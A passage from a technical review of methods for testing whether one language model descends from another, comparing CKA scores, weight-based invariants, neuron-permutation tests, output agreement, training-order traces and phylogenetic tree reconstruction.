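The choice of parent looks more important. Most of the low scores between unrelated models come from comparisons with Llama-2-7b or its chat version. Neither appears in the comparisons where Tang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found high scores between unrelated models. Scores between related models also seem to depend on the parent. Llama-2 scored 0.996 with a descendant trained on 700 billion more tokens, while Qwen3-1.7b scored only 0.674 with its Instruct version.

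One possible explanation is that a few very large activations dominate Llama-2's representation of TruthfulQA. Such activations tend to occur at particular tokens, such as punctuation, and REEF uses only the last token of each input. If only some inputs end in a token that triggers a large activation in Llama-2, CKA will mostly measure whether the other model has large activations on the same inputs. Descendants would inherit this pattern and score near 1, however long they were trained afterward. Unrelated models, whether GPT-2 or Mistral, would lack it and get similarly low scores. If this explanation is right, changing the input endings would change the scores.

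The scores for Sheared-Llama fit this explanation. Tang and colleagues measured them again instead of copying the published figures:

| Version of Sheared-Llama | Zhang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3b, pruned only | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1.3b, with further pretraining | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 1.3b, then fine-tuned on conversations | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 2.7b, pruned only | 0.93 | 0.63 |
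| 2.7b, with further pretraining | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 2.7b, then fine-tuned on conversations | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the second set of scores, fine-tuning on conversations raised the 2.7b model's similarity to Llama-2 from 0.67 to 0.999. The fine-tuning hardly changed the weights, and Tang and colleagues' weight-based measure gives the two versions almost the same similarity to Llama-2 (0.407 and 0.404). A small change in weights could have such a large effect on CKA if it switched a few large activations on or off.

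This is still a guess, but one could test it by leaving out the inputs with the largest activations and recomputing the scores. If it is right, REEF detects a signature that descendants of Llama-2 inherit and other models lack. But that signature would be specific to one family, and there would be no reason to expect REEF to work as well on others.

Large activations can't fully explain the disagreement, because there is a similar one over a method that doesn't use the activations of layer 18. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied CKA to changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a Transformer uses. It reported scores below 0.22 for unrelated models, while Tang and colleagues got an average of 0.75 with the same method.

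How the data are prepared may matter too. In reproducing REEF for *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before computing CKA, which they call REEF's established convention. Tang and colleagues mention no such step. In the earlier example with four inputs, dividing by the standard deviation would make the two networks identical and raise their CKA from 0.47 to 1. With this step, CKA is still invariant to reordering the neurons but no longer to rotation.

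The settings also appear to have varied within the original paper. FuseLLM scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7b and 0.62 with MPT-7b. The angle whose cosine is CKA obeys the triangle inequality, and these scores correspond to angles of 1.6 and 51.7 degrees. If both scores used the same inputs and layer, the angle between Llama-2 and MPT must be between 50.1 and 53.3 degrees, which means a CKA of 0.60 to 0.64. But *SELF*, which reports following REEF's protocol, gives 0.21 for Llama-2 and MPT on TruthfulQA, so the two sets of scores can't both come from the same procedure.

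Counting the papers on each side is therefore not very informative. *SELF* took its scores for derived models from the REEF paper. *ATTNDIFF* gives many of the same scores to four decimal places, and so does *FNF* for the merged model. To settle the question, somebody would have to run each published version of the procedure on the same pairs of models, changing the inputs, the token, the scaling and the estimator one at a time.

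### Which null baseline does lineage need?

Shuffling the inputs gives too low a baseline for testing lineage, because even unrelated models learn similar tasks from similar text. The right baseline is the score between independently trained models on the same inputs, at the same layer, with the same estimator. This baseline depends on the parent model and the inputs. For Llama-2-7b, it was about 0.22 on TruthfulQA and 0.63 on film reviews. For the base and Instruct models that Tang and colleagues tested, it was 0.65 after debiasing.

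The choice of baseline changes how impressive a score looks. A related pair in that last experiment had an average debiased CKA of 0.80. Measured from zero, this is 80% of the way to a perfect match. Measured from the unrelated average, it is only

$$\frac{0.801-0.646}{1-0.646} \approx 0.44,$$

or 44% of the way.

One could turn this into a test by collecting reference models known to be independent of the parent and calculating a p-value as for shuffled inputs, with models in place of shuffles. Shuffles take almost no compute, but each reference model has to be a separately pretrained network. With 20 of them, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Showing that a match would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times would require at least 1,000 reference models, and there aren't that many independently pretrained large language models.

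The p-value is also valid only if an unrelated suspect is no more likely to resemble the parent than the reference models are. If the reference models are GPT-2 and a few other old models, a recent suspect could look derived from the parent even when it isn't. The reference models should match the suspect in release date, architecture and training data, but such models are the hardest to find.

### Would a higher cutoff help?

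A higher cutoff would work better than 0.5 on the models Tang and colleagues tested, but it is unclear how many related models it would miss.

*ATTNDIFF* reports REEF's results at several cutoffs for 36 descendants of Llama-2-7b and 33 unrelated models. At a cutoff of 0.25, REEF identified 31 of the descendants but also misclassified 5 of the unrelated models as descendants. At 0.5, it identified 28 descendants and misclassified none of the unrelated models. At 0.9, it identified only 23 descendants, so in this collection raising the cutoff above 0.5 lost true matches without preventing any false ones.

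A cutoff of 0.9 may be too low for other families, since ChatGLM2 and Llama 3 scored 0.91. But it would also miss some very closely related models. When Tang and colleagues used REEF to compare three models with quantized copies of themselves, the pairs scored 0.73 to 0.85.

*SELF* reports a broader test of REEF on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages. REEF gave a randomly chosen related pair a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 88% of the time. With the cutoff set so that only 1% of unrelated pairs passed, 63% of related pairs passed.

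These error rates can be turned into the chance that an accusation is right. If a share π of the tested pairs is related, *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the share of unrelated pairs wrongly called related, then the share of accusations that are right is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

| Pairs tested | True positive rate | Unrelated pairs called related | Accusations that are right |
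|---|---|---|---|
| 98 related, 672 unrelated, cutoff 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| The same pairs, with the LeafBench error rates | 63% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 related, 1,000 unrelated, with the LeafBench error rates | 63% | 1% | 6% |

The first row gives Tang and colleagues' findings, and the other two are calculations. The second row looks quite good partly because related pairs are unusually common in a collection built for research. Someone searching a library of 1,000 unrelated models for a single parent would expect about ten false matches and have a 37% chance of missing the parent.

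An accusation is more reliable when there is already a reason to suspect one particular model. If that model has a one in two chance of being related before the test, an accusation would be right 98% of the time at the same error rates. A score of 0.99 would then be fairly strong evidence, provided reference models score much lower on the same inputs. A score of 0.8 would be weak evidence for most of the families tested here.

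### Would ranking help?

One could also pick the candidate with the highest score instead of using a cutoff. If all the scores for a suspect are too high by the same amount, their order is still correct.

Zeng and colleagues tested REEF in this way on 22 models with documented parents. There were 19 candidate parents from several families, including close relatives such as siblings and more distant ancestors. Random guessing would pick the right parent about once in 19 tries. REEF ranked it first in 15 of the 22 cases and among the top three in 21. The mean reciprocal rank of 0.8171 implies that the true parent came second five times, third once and seventh once.

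This is much better than the result with a cutoff of 0.5, and it is probably the most favourable fair test of CKA. The seven errors may overstate the problem, because if REEF ranked a grandparent or a sibling above the parent, it still found the right lineage. By the measure used for LeafBench, REEF also scored higher at separating true parents from models of other families (97%) than from all the other candidates together (95%).

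However, some of the cases were easy in principle. Six of the 22 models were quantized copies and 13 came from ordinary instruction or conversation tuning. None were pruned or had more than one parent. The seven errors also show that ranking doesn't work for every comparison. When the wrong candidate has the higher score, as with Qwen3-1.7b and Qwen2.5-7b, changing the cutoff or the scale won't reverse the order.

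Ranking also can't distinguish a parent from the most similar unrelated model, since one candidate always comes first. If someone had ranked possible parents for Solar Open 100B, GLM-4.5-Air or another model of similar design might well have come first. Judging the top candidate would again require reference models, and the comparison would have to account for its score being the highest of 19.

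## Which traces of a parent model survive later training?

A high CKA score is weak evidence that two models are related, because unrelated models also score high and there are too few independently trained models to show how often a given score arises by chance. But besides the geometry of its parent's representations, a child model starts with the parent's exact weights, in the same order, and the parent's tendencies in predicting text. Some tests for these traces need the weight file, while others need only the activations or the model's answers to prompts.

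### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test is to write out each model's weights as one long list and take the cosine between the two lists. The weights in a model's large matrices are negative about as often as positive, so the cosine between independent models is close to zero. The test went wrong in the Solar dispute because LayerNorm multipliers are nearly all positive, which can make their cosine high even when the models are unrelated.

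HuRef, a method from 2024, uses this cosine along with a second score that doesn't change if someone reorders the neurons. To compute the second score, HuRef multiplies a product of weight matrices on both sides by the embeddings of a few thousand tokens (the vectors that represent them at the model's input). This gives a table, called an invariant term, with one row and one column per token. Any reordering of the neurons cancels out in the product, so HuRef can compare two models' tables entry by entry.

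Tang and colleagues tested both scores on their seven model families, using the same 0.5 cutoff at which CKA had labelled every pair as related. The weight cosine averaged 0.906 for related pairs and 0.034 for unrelated ones, and identified 77 of 84 related pairs. It didn't work on the quantized models, so it was tested on fewer pairs. The invariant terms averaged 0.933 for related pairs and 0.003 for unrelated ones, and identified 92 of 98 related pairs. Neither score labelled an unrelated pair as related.

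So weights are far more specific than representations. The difficulty is robustness, on which two papers seem to contradict each other. The table shows scores between Llama-2-7b and six of its descendants. The figures in *SELF* come from the original REEF paper, while Tang and colleagues computed their own.

| Descendant | Further training (tokens) | Weight cosine, *SELF* | Weight cosine, Tang and colleagues | Invariant terms, *SELF* | Invariant terms, Tang and colleagues |
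|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.9996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.928 | 0.500 | 0.463 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.011 | 0.533 | 0.255 | 0.018 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.508 | 0.226 | 0.016 |

For WizardMath, one paper reports a cosine of 0.025 and the other 0.9996. Their results for its invariant terms agree, so both almost certainly tested the same model. The difference probably comes from how the weights were aligned. Tang and colleagues matched corresponding weights before taking the cosine. Without that step, adding a single token to the vocabulary could misalign most of the weights. Llama-2-7b's weight list normally begins with a table that has 4,096 weights for each of 32,000 tokens,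 so one extra row would shift every later weight by 4,096 places. Only the table, about 2% of all the weights, would still match, giving a cosine of roughly 0.02.

This explanation is an inference, but the other rows fit it. CodeLlama and Chinese-Llama-2 have larger vocabularies than Llama-2, and Llemma descends from CodeLlama. Vicuna kept the original vocabulary and scored high in both papers. If the explanation is right, the near-zero cosines are an artifact of how the models were compared and don't measure how much the weights changed.

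When the weights are lined up, the cosine fades slowly with later training. Llemma's 0.508 is barely above the cutoff but far above the 0.034 for unrelated pairs. Pruning lowers the cosine much more. The six versions of Sheared-Llama, which have fewer neurons than their parent, had cosines of 0.02 to 0.03 with Llama-2, no higher than unrelated models. Their invariant terms scored between 0.29 and 0.57, above the unrelated average but mostly below the cutoff. Reordering all the neurons also lowered the cosine, to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7b and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8b, while the invariant terms stayed at 1.

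### Spectra of the weight matrices

Another way to get around reordering is to keep only a matrix's singular values, its stretching factors. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change them, and small changes to the weights can't change them much. If training adds a matrix Δ to a matrix *M*, then each singular value satisfies

$$|\sigma_i(M+\Delta)-\sigma_i(M)| \le \lVert\Delta\rVert_2,$$

where the right-hand side is the largest singular value of Δ.

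*SELF* compares two models by their attention weights. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine which earlier tokens a model attends to. Only the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$ affects the attention pattern, so someone could multiply $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix *C* and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of *C* without changing the output. *SELF* therefore uses the singular values of $W_QW_K^{\top}$ and the eigenvalues of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, neither of which this change affects. It takes the 256 largest of each from the first eight layers, rescales them, and adds up the absolute differences between the two models.

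The paper sets the cutoff at a distance of 24. Llemma was 12.7 from Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-Coder was 21.0 from Qwen2.5-7B, while the ten unrelated models were all more than 34 from either parent. The pruned Sheared-Llama models, which the weight cosine had failed to identify, were also below the cutoff, though one was close to it at 23.3. The paper chose the cutoff from the gap between these groups of models, so these results can't show how well it would work on new ones.

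He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compress a model much further. In most current language models, each layer contains a "gate" matrix that controls how strongly its neurons respond. He and colleagues take the largest singular values of this matrix, divide them by their sum to get shares $s_i$, and compute

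$$f = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\log s_i\Big).$$

*f* is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. If four directions have equal shares, *f* is 4, and if one direction dominates, *f* is close to 1. They then average *f* within each of eight consecutive groups of layers, giving eight numbers per model, and compare two models by linear CKA, which for a single column of numbers is the squared Pearson correlation.

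On an initial set of 29 pairs, related models, including pruned and quantized ones, scored at least 0.91, while unrelated models scored at most 0.23. HuRef's invariant terms also separated the two groups perfectly on these pairs, but REEF ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 89% of the time.

The method did worse on a larger set of 120 pairs. At a cutoff of 0.9, it identified 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. If the eight numbers in each model were independent and normally distributed, a squared correlation above 0.9 would occur about once in 3,000 pairs, so four in 90 is far too many to be chance. Unrelated models evidently tend to distribute their directions over depth in similar ways. In a search of 1,000 unrelated models, that error rate would produce about 44 false matches.

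The score is also fairly easy to lower on purpose. He and colleagues lowered a fine-tuned Qwen model's score to 0.89, just below the cutoff, while raising the model's perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) by only 3%.

### How to simulate a thousand unrelated models

All these methods need a cutoff, and the cutoff depends on which unrelated models researchers happened to test. Zhu and colleagues avoid this dependence by deriving a null baseline from the arbitrary order of neurons, without training any reference models.

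The argument has three steps.

1. Standard random starting weights don't favour any order of the neurons. If $\theta^0$ is a set of starting weights and π a reordering, then $\pi(\theta^0)$ was exactly as likely to come up as $\theta^0$.
2. Standard training treats every neuron alike. Starting from the reordered weights gives the same finished model, but with its neurons reordered. If *A* stands for the whole training process, $A(\pi(\theta^0)) = \pi(A(\theta^0))$.
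3. It follows that a finished model and any reordering of it were equally likely outcomes of training.

An investigator can therefore shuffle a finished model's neurons (moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it) to get another model that training could just as well have produced. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable with the original. Making one takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pretrain another large model.

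The test compares the original with a suspect using any score, such as the distance between their weights, and then compares each of *T* shuffled copies with the same suspect. If the suspect is independent of the original, it is no more likely to match the original's order than any other, so the original is equally likely to hold any rank among the *T* + 1 models. As with shuffled inputs, the p-value is one plus the number of copies that match the suspect at least as well as the original does, all divided by *T* + 1.

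If the models are unrelated, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking above all 99 shuffled copies. Fine-tuning leaves the parent's neurons in the same positions, so when one model is a fine-tuned child of the other, the original order ranks above every shuffled copy and *p* is 0.01.

This guarantee holds whatever data the two models learned from, so convergence can't produce false positives more often than the p-value allows. It also requires no assumptions about how the suspect model was trained, so an accuser only needs to be sure how their own model was trained. The guarantee can fail if, for example, a training procedure gives neurons different learning rates according to their position, but such exceptions are rare in practice.

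Shuffling also makes the plain distance between two models' weights useful for detecting kinship. Earlier work had found that this distance is sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing it with the distances measured on the shuffled copies puts every pair on a common scale.

To get a p-value below one in a million this way, one would need a million shuffles. Zhu and colleagues use a shortcut. They match each neuron in one model to a neuron in the other so that the total similarity of the matched pairs is as high as possible. If neuron *i* is matched to neuron $m_i$ and there are *h* neurons, the rank correlation between the positions is

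$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i (m_i-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

The correlation *r* is 1 for a perfect copy, because every neuron matches the one in the same place, and close to zero for an unrelated model, because the matching is a random shuffle. The distribution of *r* under random shuffling is known. With 10,000 neurons, even a correlation of 0.1 would have a p-value below 10⁻²², so the test can detect a very faint trace. The results from all the layers can then be combined, because they are independent under the null hypothesis.

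Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 69 related and 141 unrelated pairs. With this shortcut, every related pair had a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, near the limit of what the computer can represent. That includes Llemma, whose weight cosine had dropped to about half. The original Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, which share a developer and an architecture but not their starting weights, had an unremarkable p-value of 0.60.

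They also ran the control that the CKA studies lacked, training two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo architecture on the same data and changing only the starting weights and data order. Across four checkpoints, the p-values from matching neurons by their weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. Training stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal run, but this test's guarantee doesn't depend on the length of training.

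The best-known model tested was Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral. Its p-value with Llama-2-70B was again too small for the computer to represent, so Miqu wasn't independent of Llama 2. Two other models of the same size and design, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test can't show which model came from which, although the dates do in this case. It would also give the same result for two siblings with a common parent.

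Anyone can defeat the test by shuffling a copied model's neurons, so Zhu and colleagues designed a version that does not rely on their original order. In layers with a gate, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, applies a simple function to one, and multiplies the results. A shuffle therefore has to move both sums together. The new test matches the neurons of two models twice, once using the first sums and once using the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They should agree for related models, even after a shuffle, whereas for unrelated models each matching is essentially random.

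There is no proof that this version's scores are true p-values, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. All 69 related pairs scored below the computer's numerical limit. The trace remained after Zhu and colleagues replaced a layer of Vicuna with a new one, twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate it. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. The one slightly worrying result is a score of 0.027 for the two OLMo models at the last checkpoint. It isn't a serious concern, because if the four checkpoints were independent, at least one would score that low about 10% of the time.

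Because the test works layer by layer, it can also trace parts of a model. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had supplied the smaller model's 28. In the first layer, the 8,192 neurons that remained came from all over the original 14,336.

Of the methods that require a model's weights, this one can most justifiably be called a test of lineage. But it requires the full weights of both models, and a company that offers its model only through a chat window will not release them.

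### Changes from layer to layer

The method that Tang and colleagues propose uses activations, as CKA does, but looks at how they change on the way through the network. Each Transformer layer adds something to the activations it receives. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the activations at the last token of an input after *l* layers, and $d^{(l)} = h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}$ the change that the next layer makes. Tang and colleagues describe this change with three numbers:

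$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert d^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}, \qquad \delta^{(l)} = \rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)}, \qquad e^{(l)} = \lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\rVert.$$

The number ρ is the size of the change relative to what was there before, δ is the difference between a layer's ρ and the previous layer's (set to zero for the first layer), and *e* is the total distance from the starting point.

Suppose a network has two neurons per layer and its activations go from (3, 4) to (6, 8) to (6, 0). The first layer makes a change of length 5 to a vector of length 5, so ρ is 1. The second makes a change of length 8 to a vector of length 10, so ρ is 0.8 and δ is −0.2. The distance from the start is 5 after each layer, because the second layer partly reversed the first layer's change. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so reordering the neurons doesn't affect them.

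Tang and colleagues compute these three numbers for 200 inputs at every layer. For each layer, they subtract the average over the inputs to remove any general pattern that all models might share, and they rescale the three numbers so that none dominates. They measure the similarity of two models as the average cosine between their triples over all inputs and layers. If one model is deeper, they compare layers at the same relative depth.

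Across the seven families, related pairs had an average score of 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248. At a cutoff of 0.5, the method labelled all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. It was equally accurate using only ρ and *e*, although adding δ raised the scores of quantized and merged models. The pruned Sheared-Llama models scored at least 0.88, and a merged model scored about 0.8 with each of its three parents.

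The 672 unrelated pairs are not fully independent, because they all come from seven families, which give only 21 pairings of one family with another. If we count each pairing as one observation, a true error rate as high as 13% would still produce no errors one time in twenty.

When developers fine-tuned the 2.7b version of Sheared-Llama on conversations, its trajectory score with Llama-2 jumped from 0.910 to 0.9996. Its CKA jumped too, and a few very large activations could again be the cause, since they would dominate any measure based on lengths. If so, the scores above 0.999 for Llama-2's fine-tuned descendants may partly reflect a peculiarity of that family. This doesn't affect the result of the main test, which didn't include Llama-2.

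Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs access to a model's internal activations, and that other architectures and stronger attempts at evasion need more study. They fine-tuned two models to lower the score, which fell towards −1 on the inputs used for that fine-tuning but stayed above 0.5 on a different set. The owner of a model therefore has to keep the probe inputs secret, which is awkward in a dispute because the accused can't check the score without them.

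These figures come from the October 2026 paper that introduced the method. REEF also looked almost perfect in its own paper, but other teams then got much worse results with other models. The trajectory test's 100% is promising but preliminary until another team runs the test on new model families.

### Traces of the starting weights

The tests so far start from a trained parent. Another question is whether a model keeps some trace of its random starting weights after pretraining.

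Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, argue that it does. An untrained language model produces nonsense, but not perfectly even nonsense. It prefers some tokens to others, and which ones it prefers depends only on its random weights. According to *SeedPrints*, these preferences remain stable and measurable throughout training. A related paper, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), describes how to look for them when nobody has kept the untrained model. One averages each model's output vector over many inputs,

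$$\bar g = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i),$$

picks out the entries with the highest averages, and uses a statistical test to judge whether two models share the same preferences.

When a model's outputs are scores for tokens, reordering its neurons can't disguise them, because each score belongs to a particular token. But after training, a model's average output mostly reflects how common each token is in ordinary text, and this is true of unrelated models too. The seed's contribution has to be distinguishable from this shared pattern.

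Separate evidence suggests that the random seed affects the finished model's behaviour. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and found that they could still tell which model had written a text, even when the models differed only in their random seeds. But telling two known models apart is easier than recognizing one of them after fine-tuning.

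*SeedPrints* also criticizes the field for testing lineage mostly after fine-tuning, when the parent has already settled into a stable state. Most of what a model learns comes from pretraining, and the paper reports that existing methods become unreliable when the later training is large-scale pretraining. Someone who took an early checkpoint of another company's model and did most of the pretraining themselves might therefore escape the usual tests, and Tong and colleagues warn of a false sense of safety.

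Two developers who ran the same public code with the same default seed could begin with identical weights. A test that looks for traces of the seed would then count their models as related, although neither developer had copied anything. Zhu and colleagues' test has the same limitation, because it assumes that unrelated models had independent starting weights.

### Agreement on the next token

When a model is available only through a chat window or a programming interface, only its outputs can be compared, but models trained on similar data also give similar outputs. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the next-token probabilities of several models differed from those of Llama-2-7b. CodeLlama descends from Llama-2-7b, yet its probabilities differed more than those of Amber and the original Llama-7B, which do not descend from it.

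In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare a suspect model with its possible parents and with control models, which are known not to be its parents. They send every model the same large set of random prompts, chosen to have no obvious continuation, and record the first token of each reply. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they give the same token. The tester names a parent only if one candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every other model does, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

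In a trial on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights, the tester used 3,000 prompts and found between 80% and 90% of the true parent-child relationships. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were correct. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases on one benchmark and 89% on the other, so the tester was close to the best that this measure of similarity allows.

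More prompts helped it find more relationships, as one would expect, but they also made its accusations less reliable. These are the results for the benchmark with the more varied models:

| Prompts | Accusations that are right | Relationships found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts can make a false accusation more likely, unlike in most statistical tests, where a larger sample makes both kinds of error rarer. This is because the test only measures whether one model is more similar to the suspect than the others are, which can be true for reasons other than descent. Suppose an unrelated candidate agrees with the suspect on 40% of prompts and the closest control agrees on 38%, because the candidate learned from more similar text. With 1,000 prompts, chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p ≈ 0.18), but with 10,000 it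 rarely would (p ≈ 0.002). The tester would then wrongly report the candidate as a parent, even though the difference in similarity is real.

Unlike the shuffled copies in Zhu and colleagues' test, control models don't necessarily show what independence would look like, so the results depend heavily on which controls are chosen. When Nikolić and colleagues cut the control set to four randomly chosen models, the share of correct accusations fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialized models for medicine and programming. A suspect that writes code needs other coding models as controls. The problem is easier when there is already one particular suspected parent, and nearly all the accusations in that case were correct.

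Nikolić and colleagues assumed that the suspect's developer was not trying to evade the test. They leave deliberate disguise to later work.

### The order of the training data

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a trace in the outputs that convergence can't produce. A palimpsest is a parchment whose older text is still faintly visible beneath newer writing. Later training similarly overwrites part of what a language model learned earlier, so models tend to give slightly higher probability to passages from late in training than to passages from early on.

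Developers normally shuffle their data at random before training, so the order is unique to one training run, even if another developer uses exactly the same texts. To test a suspect model, the original developer takes a sample of the training passages, obtains the probability the model assigns to each, and computes the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training run. If the suspect model is independent of that run, the expected correlation is zero, whatever the data contain. As with shuffled neurons, the test gives an exact p-value.

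The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a correlation of 0.01 over a million passages is ten standard errors from zero. Some passages are easier to predict than others for any model, so subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-probabilities reduces the noise. This cut the number of queries by about a factor of ten.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the order of their training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six models. Two of the six were OLMo models, which still had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The clearest failures were three small Pythia models, each with 1.4 billion weights. Fine-tuning had removed the trace from these models, but it had also badly damaged them, making them much worse at predicting their original training data.

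Traces of the order in which a model saw its training data can survive extensive further pretraining. One OLMo model went through its data once, then continued for another 2.3 trillion tokens in a new order. The order of the first pass was still detectable (p < 10⁻⁴), though detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

The method also unexpectedly showed that the documentation for Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training works, is almost certainly wrong. The documentation says that duplicates were removed from the training data, but the model's probabilities matched the order of the data with the duplicates left in, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

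Sometimes an investigator can't send prompts to a suspect model and has only text that it may have written. One option is to count how many eight-token phrases in the text also occur in each part of the training data, and check whether later parts have more matches. Even on text from an unmodified model, this took several hundred thousand tokens to work, so a single social media account would not provide enough text.

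The other option is to repeat the last stretch of training several times from a late checkpoint of the original model, with the data in a different order, and check whether the text is more probable under the original than under the repeats. With very small models, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With two retrained versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. In the small-model experiments, the test stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

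All of these tests require a record of the training order, which few companies publish. A developer can run them privately on a suspected copy, but outsiders then have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an independent party could repeat the test.

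## Can a family tree of models be reconstructed?

The tests described so far compare two models at a time, but Hugging Face, the main public library, holds over a million models, few of them well documented. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, examined the documentation of more than 800,000 models. About 60% had no description page, or one with no useful information about the model's origin. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that fewer than half of the remaining pages name the immediate parent, because many give only the base model of the whole family.

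Biologists have algorithms that turn a table of distances between species into a family tree, and some researchers now apply them to models.

### From distances to a tree

The usual choice is neighbor-joining, which Saitou and Nei published in 1987. Suppose that four models have these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
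| D | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The numbers come from a tree in which A and B have one parent, C and D have another, and the distance between the two parents is 1. A and C are each at distance 1 from their parent, while B and D, which had much more training, are each at distance 4.

The closest pair is A and C, so an algorithm that simply joined the closest models would get the tree wrong. Neighbor-joining corrects for models that are far from everything. If there are *n* models and $r_i$ is the sum of model *i*'s distances to the others, it computes

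$$Q_{ij} = (n-2)\,d_{ij} - r_i - r_j$$

and joins the pair with the lowest value. The sums are 14, 20, 14 and 20. *Q* is therefore 10 − 34 = −24 for A and B, −24 for C and D, and −22 for every other pair. The algorithm joins A and B at a new point *u*, whose distance from A is

$$\frac{d_{AB}}{2}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{2(n-2)} = 2.5-1.5 = 1.$$

That leaves 4 for B. In the table, *u* now replaces A and B. Its distance to C is (3 + 6 − 5)/2 = 2, and its distance to D is (6 + 9 − 5)/2 = 5. Repeating these steps recovers the original tree exactly.

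Neighbor-joining works here because the distances add along the branches and the history is a tree, in which lines that have split never rejoin. To check this, one can divide four models into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and add up the distances within the pairs. On a tree, the two largest sums must be equal. Here the three sums are 10, 12 and 12, so the table passes. But neighbor-joining returns a tree for any table, even one filled with random numbers, so getting a tree from it is no evidence that the models' history is a tree.

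Distances between models needn't add up. Fine-tuning on different tasks tends to change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, because there are so many directions available. Two children that are each 1 from their parent would then be about 1.41 apart in a straight line instead of 2. (The squares of the distances would add.)

### PhyloLM

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, took their distance from population genetics. They cut lines of mathematical text short, somewhere between the 20th and 100th character, and had each model continue 128 such fragments 32 times each. They kept only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide text into tokens differently. In their analogy, a fragment is a gene, a continuation is an allele (one of the variants of a gene), and a model is a population in which each allele has a certain frequency. If $P_1(a\mid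 g)$ is the frequency of continuation *a* after fragment *g* in the first model, the similarity is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g,a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance is −log *S*. This is another cosine, between two lists of frequencies. Suppose there is only one fragment with two possible continuations, which the first model gives 75% and 25% of the time and the second gives equally often. Then *S* is 0.5/0.559, or about 0.89, and the distance is 0.11.

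The logarithm matters for the tree because, if each round of training multiplied the similarity by some factor, it would turn those factors into distances that add. Geneticists have models of mutation that lead to distances of this kind, but Yax and colleagues borrowed the formula by analogy and didn't derive it for fine-tuning.

The PhyloLM paper tested its method on nine models from the Mistral family whose developers had disclosed their origins. Three of them (OpenHermes-2.5, OpenChat-3.5 and Zephyr-beta) came from Mistral-7B and had five children between them. Given only the five youngest models, PhyloLM recovered the correct tree. The result is encouraging, but the test was small: five models can form only 15 different branching trees if one ignores the root, so a random guess would be right about once in 15 tries.

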